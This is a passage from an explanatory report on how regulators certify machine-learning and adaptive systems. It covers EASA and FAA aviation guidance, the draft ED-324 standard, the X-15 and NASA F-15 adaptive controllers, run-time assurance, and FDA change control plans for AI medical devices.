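5. **Implement it.** They convert the model to run on aircraft hardware, and develop the ordinary code and electronics to the existing standards.
6. **Verify it again.** They check that the installed model still behaves like the trained one, and then test the whole system.

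The last step is necessary because developers usually train models on powerful computers with software unsuitable for an aircraft, and converting a model to run on board can slightly alter its results. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot detect these changes by checking the software or hardware item alone, and have to compare the models after integration.

EASA also lets developers either qualify their training tools, which means showing that the tools are reliable enough to count as evidence, or rely on checks of the finished model. It prefers developers to depend on the training environment as little as possible.

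Learning assurance restores part of the broken trace. An investigator could follow a faulty model back to its training run and images, and might find that too few of the images showed wet runways. But this doesn't explain what any individual weight does, or rule out behaviour that nobody thought to test. The new trace helps find causes, but it is weaker evidence than the old one that the software contains nothing unintended.

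Developers therefore depend more on statistical evidence. EASA expects a quantified limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Testing can supply evidence of this kind, but the amount needed grows quickly. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

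*T* ≈ 3/λ.

A developer would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the figure for a major failure. It would need about 3 billion for a catastrophic failure, where the figure is one in a billion hours. The hours would also have to represent real flights.

Conventional software could not pass a test of 3 billion hours either. Regulators accept it at level A because requirements, traceability and code reviews also give them confidence in it. These methods provide less confidence in neural networks, and at the highest levels testing cannot compensate for the loss.

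### EASA's standards-first route

EASA decided to write general guidance before approving many applications. It classifies AI by its relationship to the human user as well as by DAL. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as AI that assists people, Level 2 as AI that cooperates with them and can act under their oversight, and Level 3 as advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from severity, so a Level 1 system that only displays advice could still need a high DAL if the crew could not tell that the advice was wrong.

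The first guidance, from 2021, covered Level 1, and a second issue in 2024 added Level 2. EASA limited its initial approvals to models trained by offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. It would not accept any machine learning constituent containing items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance methods. EASA also would not accept a lower level for a network simply because it was part of a larger system.

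The restriction to offline supervised learning had support in industry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, had adopted the same scope as "a reasonable first step towards certification". But it considered uses at every level of criticality.

The guidance has little formal force, and EASA states in the 2024 issue that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can make it binding on a particular project through a special condition, a rule for designs with features that the existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA issued one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed neural networks for certification. In this condition, which is linked to the rules for small aeroplanes, EASA "requested" applicants to demonstrate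 compliance with every applicable objective in the 2021 guidance. Despite that wording, a special condition forms part of the requirements for approval. The same document lists DO-178C as advisory material. For these projects, the 2021 guidance was therefore more binding than DO-178C, although it was newer and less settled.

EASA is turning the guidance into general rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA also wanted to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

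The consultation closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's September news report *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or its second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The second proposal is behind schedule. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) had scheduled consultation on it for the first quarter of 2026 and new European Commission rules for 2027. This proposal matters more than the first in determining what binds developers, because EASA plans to adopt the general specifications by its own decision in 2027, without a Commission regulation. The specifications will therefore probably gain most of their force from the domain rules that refer to them.

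In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its technical guidance. It covers Level 3 systems and adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. Comments were due by 12 August.

### A joint standard for levels C and D

Both regulators would prefer an industry standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE and the US-based engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard uses learning assurance and the W-shaped process, and leaves DO-178C in place for the ordinary code.

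The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that do not adapt in use, at level C or below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA. A developer cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. Within that range, the objectives and evidence depend on the severity of a failure, as in DO-178C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and a later issue is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

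The standard, ED-324, is late. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's WG-114 web page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That target also looks tight, because the committee's next meeting is on 7 December. The supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard with few examples.

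EASA's main concern is that the standard may arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA has a more basic objection. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of each model:

- **Precision:** how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data
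- **Behaviour:** what it does both inside and outside its operating domain
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of its error in use
- **Confidence:** a quantitative estimate of how good its outputs are
- **Sensitivity:** how much a change in the input alters the output
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The FAA's objection is strong for neural networks. A good process gives confidence in conventional software partly because reviewers can inspect what each step produces. They can't inspect a set of weights in the same way, and a developer could follow every step and still end up with a poor model. But measurements alone are also insufficient, because a low expected error means little if the test data were unrepresentative, and reviewers need the records of data collection to discover that. Both kinds of evidence therefore seem necessary,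 and a supplier who wants to sell in both markets may have to produce both anyway.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA began in about 2022, later than EASA, and chose to learn from individual applications. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that stay fixed in use, because those regulations require a system to perform its function safely without prescribing how engineers build it. Where the usual methods of showing compliance fail, the applicant and the FAA agree on new ones in an *issue paper*, a document that records how a particular project will show compliance. General standards would follow once the FAA has more experience, which it prefers to gain where failures do less harm, such as on experimental aircraft and drones, or at low assurance levels.

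The FAA notes that ACAS X, the latest standard for avoiding mid-air collisions, already uses risk models developed through machine learning, whereas its predecessor used logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios.

The best-documented case under the issue paper process is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. Collins replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a compact neural network. The function is level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins and the FAA chose a low-stakes function so they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

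Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating domain. It also covered the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, the tools and settings used in training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that recorded the method. The method applies under several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the ordinary requirements for the network's level.

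The case shows that an applicant can get a neural network through the existing process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call it a "valuable pathfinder". It is less clear how far the approach extends. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor verification of low-level requirements, so Collins did not have to solve the two problems that most obstruct neural networks at higher levels. A conventional algorithm for the same task also existed, so engineers could presumably compare its answers with the network's across very many flights. A model that recognises runways or other aircraft has no such reference, so people have to label its test images.

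The project-by-project route lets the first applicants start without waiting for a standard, and it keeps the requirements based on real products. But the FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market, and an agreement with one company may give the next applicant little help. EASA's route is more predictable, but its general rules are not due until 2027, and developers can adopt techniques the rules don't cover before they take effect.

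### "Learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which covers both fixed models and models updated through new releases, from *learning* AI, which learns in operation. Each new version of a learned model must go through safety assurance before the developer installs it. The FAA wants future methods to make the effort for each revision proportionate, but does not specify how.

The FAA treats learning AI separately because nobody can qualify each version. A network that adjusts its weights during a flight might produce thousands of versions before landing. The FAA therefore concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself. A developer would need evidence that every change the system could make to itself would be safe, or a way to detect and stop an unsafe change in flight.

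ED-324 avoids the problem of systems that keep learning after assessment by excluding them. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This description makes sense only if the model stays the same after the assessment.

The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring of their performance or repeated certification, because they could learn things that are inaccurate or do not generalise. It regards such systems as a research topic for now, although engineers have already flown experimental controllers that learn in flight.

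## Aircraft controllers that adapt in flight

Since the late 1950s, engineers have flown controllers that adjust themselves, mostly on research aircraft. An aircraft responds differently to its controls as it changes speed, climbs or suffers damage. Most autopilots handle this with *gain scheduling*, in which engineers calculate settings for each flight condition beforehand and the controller looks them up. An adaptive controller calculates its settings during the flight, from how the aircraft is responding. It may therefore cope with conditions nobody planned for, but its designers cannot test every setting it might reach.

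### The X-15's adaptive gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at over six times the speed of sound and climbed above 350,000 feet. At that height its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, but during re-entry a small movement of the same surfaces had a large effect. One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted the *gain*, the number of degrees the control surfaces move for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation rate. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, the controller overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates.

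NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gain. It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared in the control signal, which meant the system was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. During re-entry, the controller damped unwanted motion earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s.

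The method required the oscillation to be visible whenever the gain was too high. But a large or rapid command could push the electronics to their limits and mask the oscillation. The controller then raised the gain further, and the control loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and then sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could also remove control in the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

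### The accident of November 1967

The same instability occurred on 15 November 1967, in a flight that killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

- **10:31:07:** One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.
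- **10:31:28:** Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. The aircraft later drifted off its heading, while ground control told him that he was looking "real good".
- **10:34:01:** Adams reported a spin.
- **10:34:30:** The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- **10:34:37:** The adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.
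- **10:34:54:** The aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the final oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams would probably have prevented it if he had disengaged the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. But they say the accident began with the electrical disturbance, and think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. They also blame the cockpit display, which used one critical instrument in two modes.

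In an earlier simulation study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky attributed more of the accident to the controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and developed a similar oscillation, but with a modern adaptive controller it recovered from the same fault. They claim that with modern controllers every X-15 flight would have been safe. That claim is too strong, because the 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulation left out the displays and ground control and didn't reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. A better controller might well have prevented the final oscillation, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have prevented the spin.

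The accident also exposed a weakness in how the programme classified equipment. According to Barshi and colleagues, managers did not consider experiments flight-critical, so they had not required environmental tests of them. NASA (2015) adds that designers accepted the experiment for all conditions because it had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, which were a different operating domain. Equipment that the programme had treated as low-tier could therefore disturb systems on which the pilot's life depended.

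### NASA's learning F-15

In the 2000s NASA used a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test neural networks that learned in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Its first generation used a pre-trained network to estimate how the undamaged aircraft would respond, and this network did not change in flight. A second network learned how a failure had changed that response. According to a NASA fact sheet, the second network mapped the aerodynamic changes and supplied them to the flight controller.

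The system that flew in 2006 worked more directly. A fixed controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements for each pilot command. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, then added corrections whenever the aircraft did not respond as intended. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe each network as essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. Every 0.0125 seconds, the learning rule changed the weights by

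Δ*W* = −*G*(*eB* + *L*|*e*|*W*)Δ*t*,

where *W* stands for the weights, *e* for the error signal, *B* for the inputs and Δ*t* for the time step. *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term moves each weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and the second, scaled by *L*, pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit.

The engineers restricted the learning in several ways:

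- **Dead zones:** The networks ignored small errors. The threshold was 120% of the errors seen when engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without any failure.
- **Weight limits:** No weight could exceed a set size, which capped the corrections.
- **Separate computers:** The networks ran on a research processor, while the flight-critical processor contained limits and safety monitors.
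- **Gradual testing:** Pilots flew with each failure before engaging the networks, and engineers increased the severity in steps.

One simulated failure froze the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. With the networks engaged, the pitch response generally improved, but the interaction between pilot and aircraft tended to cause roll oscillations. NASA later redesigned the controller to make these oscillations less likely, and the new version performed significantly better in flight.

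The other failure made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, without the networks, the mildest failure setting left a gain margin of 5.3 decibels, meaning that the gain in the control loop could fall by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting, a fall of only 7% would have been enough. Pilots flew all but the most severe setting with the networks engaged, and the stability margins improved, but the networks' weights kept changing as the pilots manoeuvred.

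The results are hard to use as evidence because the controller's weights keep changing. To analyse the frozen-stabilator flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the weights at their values from the end of a test. Their calculations therefore describe one version of the controller, which a few more manoeuvres could have changed.

### Which certification gaps have narrowed

Rockwell Collins and SIFT point out in a study of adaptive systems that civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby argued that it was unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of writing software and apply DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. He saw adaptive systems as an extreme case of a wider trend in which designers delay settling the software's final form.

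Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, asked what regulators would need before learning controllers could enter commercial service. He identified three main gaps:

- There was no certification plan or process guide.
- Engineers lacked adequate tools to show that learning would remain stable and settle on suitable values.
- They also lacked measures of how well an adaptive controller performs outside normal flight conditions.

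The first gap remains open for systems that learn in operation, which the FAA still treats as a research topic. The other two gaps have narrowed, mainly for simple controllers with tight limits. The best example is the adaptive part of the autopilot on NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions.

*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes a rocket controller in which a conventional controller produces the commands and an adaptive part multiplies them by a gain that is normally close to 1. The gain rises when the rocket responds too slowly, falls when the controller detects rapid oscillation, and returns to 1 when neither problem is present. In an early version, it could range only from 0.5 to 2. The designers took the oscillation detector from the X-15 but used it only to lower the gain. They made it a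 principle not to keep raising the gain to the point of oscillation.

The limits let engineers analyse the whole range of possible settings without approving each one. They checked the rocket's stability with the multiplier at both extremes, and tested mathematically whether any pattern of changes between them could make the rocket unstable. They knew of no stability proof that applied to the oscillation detector, so they used an approximate method. They also measured performance far outside normal conditions. In simulations, the adaptive part added an average of 5 decibels of gain margin, so the rocket could tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times as large.

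Ordinary flights provide little evidence about such a controller, because it barely acts when everything goes well. On Artemis I in November 2022, the multiplier mostly stayed within 10% of 1. This supports the claim that the controller does no harm, but is little evidence of whether it would save a failing rocket. NASA had therefore flown the software on an F/A-18 fighter through 95 rocket-like trajectories, many with deliberate faults.

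The rocket's success is not conclusive evidence for neural networks, because its adaptive part is simpler. It adjusts one number per axis and has no lasting memory, whereas the F-15's pitch network alone had seven interacting weights. The verification study still took a team about two years, and NASA did not need a civil regulator's approval.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance avoids the need to verify the adaptive controller itself. Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground and a neural network controls its descent.

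1. The network proposes an action, such as descending faster.
2. A verified monitor checks whether the drone could still recover if it carried out the action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, a switch gives control to a verified backup, which stops the descent.
4. The network may regain control once the drone is well clear of the limit.

To show that this works, engineers define a *safe region*, here every height above 30 metres, and a smaller *recoverable region*. The recoverable region contains every combination of height, speed and other conditions from which the backup can keep the drone inside the safe region. Whenever the monitor leaves the network in control, every condition that the drone could reach before the backup takes over has to be within the recoverable region. The developer therefore has to prove three things:

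- **The backup** can recover from anywhere in that region, including in the worst expected wind and with the heaviest load.
- **The monitor** detects the approaching boundary despite sensor errors, and no single fault can disable it and mislead the backup as well.
- **The switching time**, including sensing and computation, never exceeds a known maximum.

Suppose that the drone is descending at 10 metres per second and that switching takes up to 0.3 seconds. During that time the network could accelerate the descent by 5 metres per second squared, so the drone could fall 3.2 metres and reach 11.5 metres per second. If the backup can slow the descent at the same rate, it needs another

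11.5² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 13.2 metres.

If the altimeter can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to act by the time the altimeter reads about 48.5 metres. Doubling the switching time would raise that height by more than 7 metres. A larger allowance is safer, but the backup then interrupts harmless flying more often.

This proof does not depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it can remain valid while the network learns. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) similarly argues that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should stop that behavior from affecting safety.

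The main standard for run-time assurance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The 2017 edition covered drones, and the current one covers aircraft systems generally. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. ASTM requires the run-time assurance components to meet the design assurance level set by the safety assessment. Developers therefore do the demanding assurance work on simpler software that can meet the objectives of DO-178C, rather than on the network.

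F3269 is a voluntary standard, so an applicant still has to persuade the regulator to accept it for a particular aircraft. An FAA engineer co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explaining the thinking behind its revision, which suggests some interest from the regulator. EASA may be harder to persuade, because it initially refused to accept the surrounding system as grounds for lowering a network's assurance level.

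### Where run-time assurance fails

The method requires a backup that works when the main controller doesn't. A small drone may be able to land or open a parachute, but an airliner has to keep flying. A working backup is even harder to provide when the main controller is meant to rescue a damaged aircraft. With the most severe stability failure, the F-15's conventional controller had almost no margin left, so switching off the networks could have removed the help the pilot needed most. Damage can also shrink the recoverable region, so a monitor that still uses the region calculated for an intact aircraft may act too late.

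A monitor also cannot respond to a hazard it cannot measure. The F-15's adaptive system could not measure its stability margin directly, only the errors in the aircraft's response. The X-15's gain adjuster was in effect a crude monitor for instability, and it failed because saturation masked the one signal it used. On the driverless vehicle in Hall 3, a monitor could easily enforce the speed limit. But if the camera model overlooked a kneeling worker, the monitor could stop the vehicle only if it had another way to detect people.

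## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with specified future changes to it. The manufacturer lists the changes, and the tests each must pass, in a *predetermined change control plan*. If a retrained model passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

### When a software change needs review

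The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I up to Class III. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a device's risk and novelty determine its route to market, and many low-risk devices need no review beforehand. The main routes are:

- **510(k) notification:** The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. This is the most common route.
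- **De Novo classification:** This is for a new type of Class I or II device that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval:** This is the strictest route, mainly for Class III. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

The route also determines which later changes need review, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains. After a 510(k), the manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. After premarket approval, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplementary application. For smaller changes, the manufacturer keeps its own records.

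Retraining a diagnostic model can change its answer for any patient, so a retrained model could easily cross either threshold. A company that retrains its model every three months might need four submissions a year.

### From "locked" algorithms to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem. The debate at the time was about "locked" algorithms, which are fixed models, and adaptive algorithms, which learn in operation and so could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

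The FDA proposed that manufacturers specify in advance the changes they expected and how they would control them. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, under the proposal, developers would also be accountable for performance in real use and would need new approval if the intended use changed.

An action plan followed in 2021. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a period when the FDA set policy by precedent, authorising the first plans for device changes case by case. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022. Under the provision in *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan.

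The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes. A company therefore can't get an inadequate model approved by promising to improve it later. The FDA may also require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements for each change, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

The law covers many kinds of device, but the FDA wrote its guidance specifically for AI. It published a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences between the two. The most notable was that the final version's title covers AI in general instead of only machine learning. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

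### The three parts of a plan

The FDA recommends that a plan contain:

1. **A description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will implement them, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. Suitable changes include better accuracy through retraining, compatibility with new scanners, and a few extra inputs such as the patient's age. The device has to keep its intended use.
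2. **A modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria beforehand.
3. **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control those risks. It also considers how the changes would affect one another, and their cumulative effect if it made them all.

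A table can link each change to the methods that apply to it. These links remain valid after retraining, unlike the links between code and requirements in DO-178C.

### An X-ray model retrained on new hospitals' data

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and to extend the device to new X-ray machines.

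To see how this might work, suppose that the original model detects 90% of misplaced tubes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 85% of well-placed ones (its *specificity*). The company wants to retrain it on images from eight new hospitals. The figures here are invented, but the process follows the FDA's recommendations:

1. **Separate the data.** Before training starts, the company assigns five hospitals to training and three to testing. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Otherwise a model could score well by learning the peculiarities of particular hospitals.
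2. **Establish the right answers.** Radiologists label each image by the method in the plan. The company keeps the test images away from the engineers developing the model.
3. **Retrain.** The engineers compare candidate models on *tuning data*, which are also separate from the test images, and choose one.
4. **Test.** The company runs the original model, the current one and the new one on the test images. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's sensitivity has to lie entirely above 90%. Its specificity may be at most 2 percentage points below the original's.
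5. **Release or reject.** If the model passes, the company releases it, updates the labelling, informs users and monitors the results. If it fails, the company records the failure and keeps the current model in use.

The size of the test matters as well as the score. If the new model detects 930 of 1,000 misplaced tubes, the confidence interval starts at about 91% and the model passes. If it detects 186 of 200, its sensitivity is also 93%, but the interval starts at about 89% and the model fails. The company may repeat a failed test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until a model passes by luck.

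The table applies the FDA's various examples to this device.

| Change | Within the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the new hospitals' images to raise sensitivity | Yes | The plan lists the change, and the model passed the tests |
| Add an X-ray machine | Yes | The plan lists the change, and performance is equivalent |
| Retrain, but label the images by a different method | No | The company did not follow the protocol |
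| Advertise better performance in children | No | The plan does not include this claim |
| Use the model on patients outside the intended population | No | The plan does not include this population |
| Detect collapsed lungs as well | No | This is a new function, even if it is just as accurate |

A "no" to any of these questions would probably require a new submission. Even an unexpected improvement can require one. In another of the FDA's examples, a retrained patient monitor turns out to predict deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

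### What binds the manufacturer

The statute and the FDA's regulations are mandatory. They determine which changes need review and require the manufacturer to control its design and production through a quality system. The guidance is advisory. The FDA uses "should" in it for what it recommends but does not require, and a manufacturer may propose another approach.

An authorised plan binds the manufacturer. If the manufacturer departs from it, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. The manufacturer usually must make a new submission to change the plan.

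Authorisation therefore turns advice into an obligation, one product at a time. A manufacturer can decline the FDA's recommendation to test each new model against the original, but once it includes that comparison in an authorised plan, it has to carry it out. When the FDA authorises a new type of device with a plan through the De Novo route, it also expects to set *special controls*. These apply to later devices of the same type, including competitors' devices, and may contain requirements for such plans.

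### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of Fibresolve's manufacturer, describes an update made under that plan.

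The first version used only the scan, and the second adds another neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. It had to show that the new version met the original thresholds and was less than 10 percentage points worse than the first.

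| Measure | Threshold | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but the improvement was small. It detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease and produced three fewer false alarms among the other 217. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no improvement. In patients whose lung capacity was well preserved, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

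The 10-point margin is generous for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. It could allow a new version with a sensitivity of just over 31%, which would detect about a quarter fewer cases than the first version. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, so a smaller original study would have produced a looser limit.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fairer, because differences between patients can't explain the result. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and repeated use of a test set can gradually influence development. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. The patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the test gives limited evidence about performance on current scanners and patients.

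The update also shows that a plan can permit much larger changes than retraining the same model on more scans. The company added an entire network and three new inputs. The FDA can accept this because a plan limits a change mainly by its purpose and test results, and less by how much of the model it alters.

### Who checks each release

Before authorisation, the FDA reviews the device and the plan. After that, the manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether each new version has passed. The FDA's guidance does not call for an outside assessor at this stage, even for a high-risk device. The people who check a release need not have managerial or financial independence from the developer, as IEEE 1012 defines those terms. By contrast, IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the SIL rises.

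The FDA relies instead on the manufacturer's quality system, whose records its inspectors can examine. It must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the manufacturing controls do not meet its quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if failing to meet them could present a serious risk to health. Since 2 February 2026, the quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers.

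If the manufacturer later makes a submission for a different change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan. The FDA uses the summary to understand how the device now performs, and does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate.

Users and outside researchers see less. The FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes and tests but lets them leave out trade secrets. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe Fibresolve's full architecture and training procedure as proprietary, so other researchers could not reproduce the update from the paper.

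### Can small changes add up to a large one?

A series of acceptable updates could produce a model very different from the one the FDA reviewed. Suppose a plan allows each version of the X-ray model to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the previous one. After five releases, its sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 80%, even though every version passed.

This is why the FDA recommends comparing each version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the 2-point margin also applied to the comparison with the original, sensitivity could not fall below 88%, apart from measurement error. The impact assessment should cover the cumulative effect of all planned changes. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version if problems appear in use.

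The statute also allows only the version that the FDA cleared or approved to serve as a predicate for a new device, not a version changed later under the plan. Without this rule, a company could use its unreviewed changes as the starting point for the next device, and drift could continue from one product to the next.

These safeguards work best against a steady decline in something the manufacturer measures. They are weaker when overall accuracy stays the same but the model makes more errors in one group of patients and fewer in another. Suppose the X-ray test set contains 900 misplaced tubes in adults and 100 in children, and the original model detects 90% in each group. A new version that detects 92% in adults and 72% in children would still detect 900 of the 1,000, so the overall result would not change, even though the number missed in children would rise from 10 to 28.

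The FDA asks manufacturers to identify high-risk subgroups and explain how they will notice changes in performance for each group. This helps only if manufacturers think of the right groups and have enough test cases from each. A plan could also limit how often a new version may disagree with the original, which would reveal some changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. Fibresolve's two versions gave different answers for only 10 of the 300 patients, so they made mostly the same errors in that test.

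A later version can also replace the original as the point of comparison. Once the FDA clears a modified device through a later 510(k), that version can serve as a predicate, and it would probably become the baseline for the manufacturer's next plan. The FDA would then have reviewed the device's current performance, but not each update that led to it. Whether this stops long-term drift depends on how closely the FDA examines the new baseline.

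### Continuous learning and generative AI

The FDA will consider plans in which software automatically changes a model in operation. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates and discuss them with its reviewers early. But in all six of its worked examples, the manufacturer tests a change before releasing it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

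Software could test each update before adopting it, but it would need a steady supply of new cases with confirmed diagnoses, which can take a long time to obtain. In Fibresolve's test set, doctors established the diagnosis through discussion among specialists, surgical samples and long-term follow-up.

In principle, the FDA allows manufacturers to update a device differently for different hospitals. One of its examples is a ventilator model that the manufacturer retrains for particular sites. Each site then has its own model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about the others.

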